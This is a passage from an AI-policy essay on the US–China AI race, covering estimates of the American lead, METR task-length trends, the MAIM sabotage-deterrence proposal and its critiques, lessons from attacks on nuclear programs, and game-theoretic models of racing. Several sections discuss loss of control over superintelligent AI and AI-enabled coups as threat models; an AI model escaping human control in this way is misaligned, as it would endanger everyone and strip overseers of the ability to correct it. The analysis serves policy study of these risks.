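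Broader tests did not support this. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model significantly weaker than the newest frontier models at cyber tasks. In *On Kimi K3*, the AI blogger Zvi judged it at least four months behind overall, and more likely six. Another blogger, scaling01, explained in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that such figures differ because analysts can measure the gap at one moment, when a single strong release may shrink it, or along a trend, which would miss a real breakthrough. scaling01 doubted that Kimi K3 was a breakthrough, because it was less than twice the size of an earlier DeepSeek model.

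ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the usual seven-month estimate of the American lead, because American labs often keep their best models unreleased for months, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. That would make the true lead about nine months, the top of the six-to-nine-month estimate for December 2026.

Anthropic wants an American lead of 12 to 24 months. IFP, a think tank, estimates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the top Chinese ones, ChinaTalk reports. Based on how ability has grown with computing power in the past, that should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP calculates that distillation shortens this lead by about six and a half months, though the evidence for this figure is thin. If IFP is right, stopping distillation completely would produce a lead near the bottom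 of Anthropic's range. A 24-month lead would require something more, such as a much wider gap in computing power.

Defenses are also unlikely to stop distillation completely. Anthropic has early evidence that its new defenses cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. Chinese labs also have other advantages from being behind. For example, they can wait a few months and buy the same training data for much less.

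### What a lead is worth at the current pace

A lead of seven months is worth more when AI is improving quickly. One way to measure the pace is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found for METR that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. A lead of *m* months therefore corresponds to a factor of 2 to the power of *m* divided by 3.6. Public models can now manage tasks of up to 27 hours. If the pace holds, the best American model will reach 100 hours in about seven months, and a follower on the same path would then be here:

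| American lead | Ratio of task lengths | Follower's task length |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 | 56 hours |
| 7 months | about 4 | 26 hours |
| 12 months | about 10 | 10 hours |
| 24 months | about 100 | 1 hour |

When the leader's AI can do two or three weeks of skilled work, the AI of a follower seven months behind can do a few days' worth, and that of a follower 24 months behind can do only an hour's worth. This gap is the strongest reason to think Anthropic's two futures would really be different.

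The largest ratios are also the least certain. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in several ways in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. But even a 10 percent change would put the ratio for a 24-month lead as low as about 70 or as high as about 170. Using the table for a lead that long also means assuming the pace will last two years.

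When AI completes longer tasks on a test, it may not bring equally large gains at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared forecasts based on the METR trend with OpenAI's data on its own staff's use of AI. The length of real tasks that AI completed 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts implied. A hundredfold advantage in task length on a test could therefore be a much smaller advantage in practice.

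The pace could also increase. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as a year ago, and that AI's help with research explains most of the change. If the doubling time halved to 1.8 months, a seven-month lead would correspond to a factor of about 15. That would make the lead more useful as a weapon, but the leader would still have only seven months for safety work, with more powerful systems to check. Unless AI sped up that work as well, the lead would provide a smaller safety margin.

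### Whether a leader would spend its lead on safety

A long lead allows a project to be careful, but the project still has to choose to be. In the 2013 model the choice is easy, because winning by a wide margin brings no more benefit than winning narrowly, and a spare lead has no other use. In practice, a company can use its lead to increase sales, and a government can use one to gain military advantage. At the pace METR has measured, a six-month pause by the leader alone would cut its advantage in the length of tasks its AI can complete by a factor of three.

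The best evidence that a leader will use its lead for safety is Anthropic's handling of its Mythos model. In April 2026 the company gave the model only to selected partners, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had anything similar. According to Anthropic, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs that month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure. Anthropic also plans to make its models harder to steal, and to monitor all its internal AI development, by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* METR's estimate suggests that the company is already near that point.

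In both cases Anthropic spent money and effort, or gave up early sales, but did not slow its research. Aschenbrenner imagined a larger sacrifice, and there is less evidence that anyone would make it. In the good future Anthropic describes, the American lead is still growing in 2028, which is hard to reconcile with the country giving up some of that lead for safety. The paper's three requests are to close the chip loopholes, stop distillation and export American AI, and none of them would require an American developer to slow down.

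Competition at home is part of the reason. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, noted in September 2025 that frontier companies typically gave outside testers a few days to a few weeks with a new model. Two years earlier, companies had sometimes held finished models back for many months. Brundage grants that testing has become more efficient, but thinks competition explains some of the change. American models were months ahead of Chinese ones throughout this period, but that lead did little to protect testing time because each company also faced much closer American competitors. For the country to use its lead for more testing, the government would probably have to restrain all American developers at once, which is the delay at home that this view tries to avoid.

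Washington has shown little interest in Aschenbrenner's idea of using some of its lead for safety. Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks considered the lead too small to give up any of it. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes him as saying that the United States was only six to nine months ahead, so "really, every month counts." El Financiero reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all since backed some kind of slowdown, but that neither the Trump administration nor Beijing seems willing.

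A bigger lead might not change this. Qian warns that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulation, because people judge China's threat by much more than the gap between models. They also point to its engineers, electricity and data, and to how quickly its companies put AI to use. Chhabra's testimony lists several of these advantages. Qian replies that most of them matter little over the length of a slowdown, since extra electricity, for example, can't make up for missing chips. But a government that fears these advantages could feel just as unsafe with an 18-month lead as with a seven-month one. Even Amodei, who called for a slowdown in September 2026, wants the lead to be as large as possible.

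A six-month delay would leave 18 months of a two-year lead, but only one month of a seven-month lead. By this rough test, which uses Aschenbrenner's numbers, the United States doesn't yet have a big enough lead for the caution he had in mind. ChinaTalk is more hopeful, because Chinese labs learn so much from American models. If American labs held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese labs would have about six months' less material to learn from, and the gap might barely change. Limits on American labs' computing power would shrink the lead, but probably not eliminate it.

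Under the plan to stop distillation first and slow down later, stopping distillation would lengthen the American lead but also make Chinese progress less dependent on American progress. A later American pause would then slow China less, so each month of the pause would use up more of the lead.

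## The case for deterring rivals by threatening sabotage

Anthropic wants the United States to lead in AI by 12 to 24 months. If a lead that long could decide a war, China would have a motive to attack American AI projects before they finished. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) based a strategy on this motive in *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google. Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

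Hendrycks and colleagues call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state should be less willing to seek superintelligence for itself alone if it expects rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. They predict that great powers will make such threats whether or not anyone recommends them. They also want governments to make the threats more orderly, so that countries can develop AI without a war or a reckless race.

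### Why a state would sabotage a rival

A government that sees a rival nearing superintelligence has reason to worry. The rival may use it to develop weapons that defeat nuclear deterrence and then dictate terms, or may lose control of it and endanger every country, including its own allies. Promises wouldn't help much, because nobody could enforce them against a state with that much power. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say that American assurances of peaceful use would not reassure Russia.

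Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research done entirely by AI systems, because it could set off an intelligence explosion. They think states can prevent one, at least for now. Frontier data centers are too large and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, security at most labs is lax, and a powerful state could interrupt the supply of the best chips for months or years.

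Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, splits the prediction into three claims and gives odds for each, with the United States in the lead:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70 percent).
2. If so, China attacks American projects and delays them by at least six months (60 percent).
3. If both hold, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war (60 percent).

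Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25 percent. These are one researcher's guesses, but they show how someone can think each step is more likely than not and still expect that the whole sequence won't happen.

### From spying to open attack

States would begin with spying and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, physical strikes on AI facilities and finally hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique by David Abecassis at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains that escalating in steps gives the other side chances to back down and lets the attacker find out whether milder measures are enough.

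Under MAIM, a state acts before its rival's project is complete, whereas each superpower in the Cold War threatened to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore compare MAIM to American efforts to preempt Iran's nuclear program. They add that the threat can work even if the victim never learns who carried out the sabotage, because the prospect of losing the project is the deterrent.

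For the arrangement to be stable, its supporters want governments to do several things:

- tell each other which projects they would find intolerable, and keep talking as the technology changes
- maintain the ability to spy on rival projects and disable them
- build large data centers away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people
- avoid fortifying AI projects so heavily that rivals suspect a bid for dominance
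- develop inspections that can tell a dangerous project from a data center serving ordinary customers
- keep the most dangerous AI out of the hands of anyone who would not respond rationally to threats

Leaving one's own projects open to attack is the hardest of these to accept. Delaney suggests that governments that favor MAIM should forgo the highest grade of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see into their projects and could disable them without missiles. Aschenbrenner and Anthropic want nearly the opposite, because they expect China to steal whatever American labs fail to protect. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that accepting MAIM would also mean locking in today's balance of power and giving up the chance to use AI to make the world more democratic.

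### Whether a state can see what to threaten

Governments can most easily track chips, computing power and data centers, but progress may come from better algorithms or model designs, as Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, needed much less infrastructure than leading American models, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

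Intelligence agencies could overestimate or underestimate a rival's progress. American agencies might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a race to superintelligence, or they might miss a new model design that mattered far more. Arnold worries that each side would suspect the other of planning to strike first, and would try to strike before it. Spying adds to the tension, since a spy who can monitor a project can often steal from it too.

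Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they say this is true of any race to superintelligence. They expect intelligence agencies to spy on foreign labs and prepare attacks on data centers with or without MAIM, because that is their job. Under MAIM, states would at least have a reason to accept inspections, which would reduce the guesswork.

This is a good answer to the charge that MAIM creates the problem, but it doesn't show that MAIM would solve it. MIRI considers the proposal circular because a state is supposed to win inspections by threatening sabotage, but can't tell when to carry out the threat without inspections. The state could instead threaten something easier to find, such as assets unrelated to AI, but other states would have good reason to resist such blackmail.

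Whether MAIM works depends as much on the speed of progress as on its visibility. If a lab could go from automated research to superintelligence in days, no government would have time to respond. If progress stayed gradual, no country would get far enough ahead to be worth attacking. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects gradual progress, with superintelligence arriving in many small steps and at different times in different fields. MAIM is mainly useful between these extremes, when a dangerous gap takes months or a few years to open. In their reply to MIRI, Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections fall in this range.

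### Where to draw the line

AI development has no event as unmistakable as a missile launch. Wildeford and Delaney describe a "salami slicing" problem, in which a country advances in steps so small that none seems worth a war. MIRI adds that a model built to write ordinary software will probably also be better at AI research. Its developers can't predict exactly how good it will be, and a foreign government would know even less. The developers can also keep improving the model after training.

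Hendrycks and Khoja do propose a line, which a state crosses when it has a huge fleet of AIs design the next generation without human involvement. They also argue that deterrence can work with vague lines. American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have never specified how destructive, but no country has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. Delaney gives the similar example of Russia, which doesn't know exactly which intrusion into NATO airspace would lead NATO to shoot down its aircraft, but would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO would never shoot.

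In both examples, though, everyone would notice the act that crossed the line. Automation of research is harder to notice because it increases gradually. METR's estimate of how much AI has sped up Anthropic's work puts the company partway to the line. Anthropic has not crossed it as Hendrycks and Khoja define it, since they distinguish fully autonomous research from AI-assisted research. But a foreign agency would have to judge from outside how much of the work people still did, and could easily get this wrong.

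MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers. Governments could monitor either more easily, and would have more time to respond. But such a limit would also hold back AI that poses no threat.

### How much time sabotage would buy

MIRI doubts that sabotage could do more than slow a project. Developers watch training closely and can return to a saved version if something goes wrong, and attacks on hardware would have to reach different types of machines in many places. In tabletop exercises that Abecassis has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects. Both sides slowed down, but even physical strikes never stopped development. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, had earlier argued that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's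 homeland without nuclear weapons.

The RAND critics also questioned whether the threat gives a state any reason to stop, since it would lose the program whether it stopped or was attacked. To illustrate, suppose a program costs *C*, success is worth *G*, and sabotage stops the program with probability *q*. Racing is then worth (1 − *q*)*G* − *C*, while stopping is worth nothing, so racing is the better choice unless *q* is greater than 1 − *C*/*G*. If success is worth 20 times the cost, sabotage must work more than 95 percent of the time to deter a state. If success is worth even more, the required success rate is higher still.

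An online critique, *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, objects that MAIM doesn't settle into a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which neither side can gain by changing course alone. With the numbers above, this is correct whenever sabotage works less than 95 percent of the time. But a state that stops may benefit if its rival then holds back too. If that benefit is worth *R*, the threat works when *q* is greater than 1 − (*C* + *R*)/*G*. With *R* at five times the program's cost, the required success rate falls from 95 to 70 percent.

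A threat is therefore much more likely to work if it comes with an offer of mutual restraint. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly describe deterrence as a path to enforceable agreements. Delaney expects that if China were worried enough to attack American projects, it would probably also accept limits on its own projects.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond to the objection that sabotage only delays AI projects by arguing that delay is enough. A state that expected attacks would have to spend money on defenses that it could have spent on research. It would also have a reason to avoid the activities most likely to provoke an attack, such as using AI to improve AI in a recursive loop. If it fortified its projects and refused to negotiate, its rivals would learn something about its intentions.

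At the pace METR has measured, even a temporary delay caused by sabotage could make a developer lose the race, though it would be only a nuisance in a slower-moving technology. Rivals therefore have a reason to try sabotage, and the victim has a reason to take it very seriously.

### Whether sabotage would start a war

The state under attack could threaten to hit back. Wildeford and Delaney note that the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might decide it would rather risk American domination than nuclear war. The United States could encourage that choice by promising massive retaliation, fortifying its data centers and concealing its progress. Wildeford and Delaney call this approach risky, but they don't think it is obviously riskier than MAIM would be without clear agreement on red lines.

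Mazarr thinks MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. Nuclear peace depended on each side's ability to retaliate after any attack, which made it pointless to strike first, whereas under MAIM states keep the peace by being ready to strike first. He and his RAND colleagues warned that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror," because there is so little certainty about when a project becomes dangerous.

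Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the state seeking total dominance is the aggressor, and that sabotage in response can be self-defense. A ladder that starts with mild measures would leave time to negotiate. They think secret, heavily fortified projects would cause more panic than visible and vulnerable ones. Their argument is plausible if both governments have agreed on the ladder beforehand. Otherwise, the victim of a first cyberattack might not know whether the attacker meant it as a warning or as the start of something larger.

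The critics also doubt that governments would dare to carry out such sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney wrote that people see training an AI model as normal and firing missiles at a data center as unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change, arguing that mutual assured destruction would also have sounded absurd in 1930.

Attacks on data centers have become more conceivable. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Middle East, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) has also brought the idea into American policy debate. Press reports on the paper say that Jacob Stokes raised the option of striking Chinese data centers if a surprise breakthrough put China close to reaching AGI first. The Iranian attack is a weak precedent, however, because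 Iran was retaliating for an American and Israeli attack, and the data centers were in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, which have no nuclear weapons.

A preventive attack is one that a state makes now because it expects a rival to be stronger later. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) consider three scenarios for how AGI might lead to such a war. They conclude that war is unlikely overall, but more likely if a state already has AGI and wants to remain the only one. The low overall risk is somewhat reassuring, but the scenario they find more likely differs from the one that most supporters of MAIM expect, in which a state that is behind attacks the leader to prevent a monopoly.

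The newsletter Import AI took the main lesson of this research to be that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. MAIM depends on that belief, because a government that thinks AI is just another industry has no reason to sabotage anyone. Delaney lists raising China's concern about superintelligence among the steps MAIM's supporters might take. Raising that concern would also make a preventive attack more likely if deterrence failed.

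Some RAND researchers would rather prepare to survive a rival's progress than threaten to stop it. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each keeps up with the other and makes its infrastructure harder to cripple. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also emphasize resilience, and recommend neither trying to win the race nor restricting it. Both proposals would suit a gradual transition better than a sudden one. If one country could leap ahead in a few months, a promise not to interfere would be hard to keep.

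### A third project that nobody is watching

Sabotage that slowed both the United States and China could let someone else catch up, as in the earlier example where a year's delay to the two leading projects let the least careful project win. Most of this debate assumes that only those two countries matter.

Hendrycks and colleagues deal with this danger mainly through nonproliferation, a separate part of their strategy that would keep advanced chips and other dangerous capabilities away from such actors. Deterrence does little here, because a state can't threaten a project it doesn't know about, and a terrorist group may not care about threats. Protection against a careless third project therefore depends on how well chip controls and similar measures work.

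For now, scale also offers some protection, because a third project that wanted to overtake the United States and China would probably need data centers too large to hide. That protection will weaken if developers learn to build powerful AI with less computing power, or spread the work over many small sites. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that AI tools will by then help with verification. Arnold replies that those tools don't yet exist, and may not exist until superintelligence is already close.

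MAIM could also make the problem worse. A lab that leaves itself open to a rival government's spies is easier for everyone else to steal from. One defender of MAIM, commenting under Wildeford and Delaney's article, counted the theft of a model as a kind of sabotage because it narrows the gap between states. But in the 2013 race model, a narrower gap reduces safety, and a careless thief would get a frontier model without having done any of the safety work. MAIM requires labs that the other great power can observe but nobody else can break into, which is difficult to arrange.

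A third country might also want to disrupt the race without hoping to win it. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American projects, since it can't compete in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja worry that countries like Russia might even prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leaders' work. They also say the prospect of an anonymous attack may deter rivals. But covert sabotage is especially dangerous when a third country is involved, because the United States might blame China for a Russian attack.

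### What attacks on nuclear programs achieved

No state is known to have disabled another's frontier AI project, so the nearest evidence comes from attacks on nuclear programs. Such attacks are rare; in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 when states targeted nuclear facilities.

Israel carried out one of the best-known attacks in June 1981, when it bombed Osirak, a reactor in Iraq. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011), which used new Iraqi sources, concluded that the attack forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical path but also led it to start a secret weapons program, which it hadn't had before. That program was very inefficient, but ten years later Iraq was on the threshold of being able to make nuclear weapons. For years before this research, many people had considered the attack a clear success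 because Iraq never built a bomb.

The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*, which summarizes Braut-Hegghammer's research, describes the earlier program as drifting, with little steady political support for a bomb. The reactor was also poorly suited to making one. Israel may have mistaken a weak program for an urgent threat and helped to create a more serious one. Arnold fears the same kind of false alarm in AI.

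Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant, more closely resembles the covert sabotage that MAIM would begin with. MIRI estimates that the worm damaged about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have affected. Ivanka Barzashka's 2013 study *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* found the evidence of its impact inconclusive and suggested that it may even have benefited Iran overall. Cyber sabotage has therefore not reliably caused even the delay its supporters want.

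The Belfer Center's policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* reviews the wider record and finds that limited strikes may halt a nuclear program for a time, but may also drive it underground and give the attacker a false sense of security. It raises particular concern about attacks on states whose nuclear technology is already advanced, because these may intensify their efforts. The United States and China are both already advanced in AI.

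The historical record better supports MAIM's assumption that states would be willing to attack. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected every case from 1941 to 2000 in which a country struck another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They found attacks more likely when the two countries had fought before, when their foreign policy interests diverged, and when the target was highly autocratic. Fear of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to hold attackers back.

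That finding supports Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that a frightened government will accept large risks. But Fuhrmann and Kreps studied attacks on countries that did not yet have nuclear weapons. The United States or China could respond to a strike on its data centers with nuclear weapons, so the finding can't settle the dispute about escalation.

AI programs would also recover from an attack differently than nuclear programs. Bombing a reactor destroys the equipment a country needs to make plutonium, but a model survives the loss of a data center if its developer has copies elsewhere, and the developer can rent or build more computing power. AI labs also earn money from their products, which gives them reasons to rebuild apart from national security. But the best chips come from a few suppliers, so a state that lost many chips might wait a long time for replacements.

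After Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq took about a decade to reach the threshold of building a nuclear weapon. Sabotage would probably delay a frontier AI project by far less than that, but even six months could matter if the other projects used the time to work on safety.

The kind of secrecy that followed Osirak could be more dangerous in AI. Hiding a bomb program doesn't make it much more likely to destroy its own country, but a hidden AI project might cut itself off from outside testers and published safety research, and its leaders would be rushing to finish before the next attack. Sabotage could make the targeted project less careful as well as slower, even if it stayed in the lead.

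Nuclear history is least useful for judging who would benefit from an attack on an AI project. Several countries can have nuclear weapons at once, so Israel could bomb Iraq's reactor without worrying that this would give another country a decisive victory. A government that sabotages the leading AI project might give that victory to another project, so it needs good intelligence on every other project close enough to win.

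## The case that racing defeats its own purpose

Supporters of an American lead and supporters of deterrence both fear that whoever builds superintelligence first could dominate everyone else. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) agree that this could happen but think it is a reason not to race. They argue that if superintelligence is powerful enough to be worth racing for, it is also too dangerous for a sensible state to race for.

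Katzke and Futerman grant two assumptions that supporters of a race usually make: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power, and that governments understand this and care above all about surviving. They then ask what would happen to a state that raced.

### The dangers for a state that races

Such a state would first risk war, because its rivals would have the same motive to attack as under MAIM. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this, and none looks promising:

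- The rival might not have noticed what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing either, and there would be no need to beat it.
- The leader might hide its project, but the construction and power use would be hard to conceal.
- The rival might think it could win, but the race would then be so close that the leader had no time to spare for safety.

Better security doesn't solve the problem, because rivals who can't keep up by stealing the leader's work have more reason to attack.

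A state that avoided war would still have to control the AI it had built. For the advantage to be decisive, the AI would have to improve so quickly that no other country's AI could keep up. Developers would then have very little time to replace safety methods that had stopped working, and an AI that could defeat the strongest armies would be extremely hard to stop. Katzke and Futerman argue that a loss of control is more likely, and worse, if the assumption behind the race is true, but they don't estimate how likely it is.

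The winning country might also lose its freedom. The few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners, which would make a coup much easier. This danger matters less to a government that already rules without free elections, and a leader who expected to control the system might even welcome it. Katzke and Futerman treat each state as a single actor trying to survive, so they leave out the possibility that leaders would gain from something that harmed their country.

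In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues named slightly different dangers: losing the race, starting a war, and losing control of AI. They are less sure about war, since politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they think an attack would become much more likely if one side's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. A race could also encourage weaker nuclear powers to automate decisions about launching their weapons, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system.

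Rendall and colleagues also question Aschenbrenner's plan to win first and negotiate safety rules afterward. The plan assumes that China wouldn't attack before the United States won, and that Washington would then make safety a priority. They see little sign that the Trump administration is concerned about safety.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Many people who consider a race inevitable think of it as a prisoner's dilemma, a game that two mathematicians at RAND devised in 1950. In the usual story, the police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both stayed silent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, apply the game to AI with these payoffs for each state:

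| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 2 |

Each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 each, although they could have had 3 each by holding back. Neither can put much trust in the other's promise to hold back, because the other would gain by breaking it.

Katzke and Futerman think the real situation is a trust dilemma, in which racing alone is worse than holding back together. Their published table appears to swap the payoffs for the cases where only one state races, so this version follows their text:

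| Trust dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

A state does better to race if its rival races, but it has no reason to race if its rival holds back. Both states racing and both holding back are therefore stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what each state expects the other to do.

The trust this requires can be modest. If the rival holds back with probability *q*, holding back has an expected payoff of 10*q* and racing has one of 2*q* + (1 − *q*), so holding back is better when *q* is above about 11 percent. Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections could work even if they were far from perfect. The exact threshold means little, though, because the payoffs are invented. It is 33 percent with the numbers that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum eventually settle on.

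Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a state that fears for its survival builds superintelligence despite the risk of losing control of it. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds the system, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If the country considers Chinese dominance as bad as a loss of control, it will go ahead. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese project to 5 percent would reverse the decision.

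Discussing the fear that the first atomic test might set fire to the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. Leaders don't have to think like Compton for Katzke and Futerman's argument to work, but they do have to fear a race more than they want to win it.

### Whether winning brings dominance

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum turn the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma by changing three payoffs. First, they lower the payoff when both states race from 2 to 1, because a race raises the risk of catastrophe. Each state still does better by racing after this change. They then lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as for mutual restraint, because the winner may not achieve dominance. Finally, they raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because cooperation would bring benefits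 of its own. Their conclusion therefore depends heavily on the assumptions that the winner may not achieve dominance and that cooperation has these added benefits.

One argument against expecting the leader to dominate is that a very advanced AI might defeat today's AI but not a system slightly behind it. If progress comes in many steps, a country might need to be 15 steps ahead, and its rivals can prevent that by stealing the leading model, training their own on its outputs, or sabotaging the project. In 2025, most AI companies were thought to be at level two or three of a common five-level cybersecurity scale, on which the top level means being able to stop the most capable states. Military power also depends on having large numbers of weapons such as drones, which even a very capable AI can't produce without factories.

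An intelligence explosion could create a gap large enough for one state to dominate others, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that it would also make a loss of control more likely. A state can't dominate anyone with an AI it doesn't control. This risk lowers the expected value of winning, but a government confident in its own engineers might not be persuaded.

AI now improves faster, so a lead of the same length means a larger gap in ability. That makes dominance somewhat easier to imagine, but nobody knows how large a gap in test results would decide a war.

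Doubt that superintelligence can deliver dominance also weakens part of the case against racing, because it gives a rival less reason to start a war. The two arguments therefore work best as alternatives. If the prize is enormous, a race is extremely dangerous, and if the prize is modest, a race is hardly worth the risk. A government might still believe it was somewhere in between, with a prize large enough to tempt it and dangers it could manage.

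Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect a race to make those dangers harder to manage. Testing a model for dangerous abilities is of little use if competition keeps its developer from stopping when the test finds some. And if racing doubles the speed of progress, researchers have half as long to use each generation of AI for safety work. Even reliable control over AI would not prevent deliberate misuse, a preventive war, or a gradual handover of power to machines. Preventing these would take laws and agreements, which are slow to make.

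They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race regardless, a case they consider unrealistic because a state's choices affect what its rival does. In 2025, they didn't think a race to AGI had begun, since researchers still moved between countries and developers still published many of their best models. If Rendall and colleagues are right that China is still not racing, the United States could cause the race it fears by preparing for one.

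### When both sides speed up in RAND's model

Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma depends on the size of the prize and the danger. Abraham and colleagues work out where one becomes the other. In their model, two identical countries each choose a baseline pace or a faster pace with less attention to safety. Exactly one of them develops AGI first and receives *A*, while the other receives *B*. If either country speeds up, both payoffs fall by *c*, which represents the risk of disaster.

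When both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of finishing first. When only one speeds up, the slower country's chance drops to *x*. Speeding up alone therefore raises a country's chance of winning by 0.5 − *x*. Both countries speed up, whatever they expect of each other, if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left side is a country's expected gain from speeding up alone. If the gain is larger than the loss, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, the game is what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which has the same structure as the trust dilemma.

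Suppose that finishing first is worth 100, finishing second is worth 40, and a country that stays at the baseline while its rival speeds up has a 20 percent chance of winning. Speeding up alone then gains 0.3 × 60, or 18. The payoffs for one country are:

| Own pace | Rival's pace | Payoff if *c* is 10 | Payoff if *c* is 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 70 | 70 |
| Faster | Baseline | 78 | 58 |
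| Baseline | Faster | 42 | 22 |
| Faster | Faster | 60 | 40 |

If speeding up carries a penalty of 10, a country still gains by doing it, whatever its rival does. With a penalty of 30, it prefers to stay at the baseline as long as its rival does too. Sharing the benefits of AGI can discourage speeding up in the same way as a higher penalty. If the country that finished second got 70 instead of 40, speeding up alone would gain only 9 before the penalty, so even a penalty of 10 would make restraint stable.

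The formula also implies that safety research can make a race more likely by making it safer. Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing safety methods with rivals, much as the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. If shared research cut the penalty for racing from 30 to 10, two countries that were already racing would be better off, with 60 each instead of 40. But two countries that were holding back would now have a reason to race, and would drop from 70 each to 60.

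In the model, a country never has a reason to hold back once its rival has sped up, because the first country to speed up causes the whole cost. In reality, a second racer might add to the danger. In the example above, holding back would become the better response if the second racer added more than 18 to the cost.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that lasts many rounds, with some chance of AGI in each. The countries earn money from ordinary AI in the meantime, and these earnings matter more when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. Restraint is then harder to maintain the more profitable the faster pace is compared with the cautious one. With a cost of 30 and a one-in-ten chance of AGI per round, a country would abandon restraint if speeding up alone earned it more than 1.3 extra per round. Since AI companies compete for customers with each new model, the faster pace probably earns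 more. Commercial competition could therefore end restraint long before AGI is close.

### Four situations in a race between unequal states

The United States and China are not identical, and a model of identical countries can't show what happens when a cautious leader faces a bolder pursuer. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, which Edward Roussel and colleagues published in May 2026, adds a leader and a laggard. Each state chooses to race or to pause, and the outcome depends on four quantities:

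- **The capability gap** is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and wealth. It is an abstract score, so it doesn't translate into months.
- **The winner's advantage** (*W*) runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, so at *W* = 1 the loser gets nothing.
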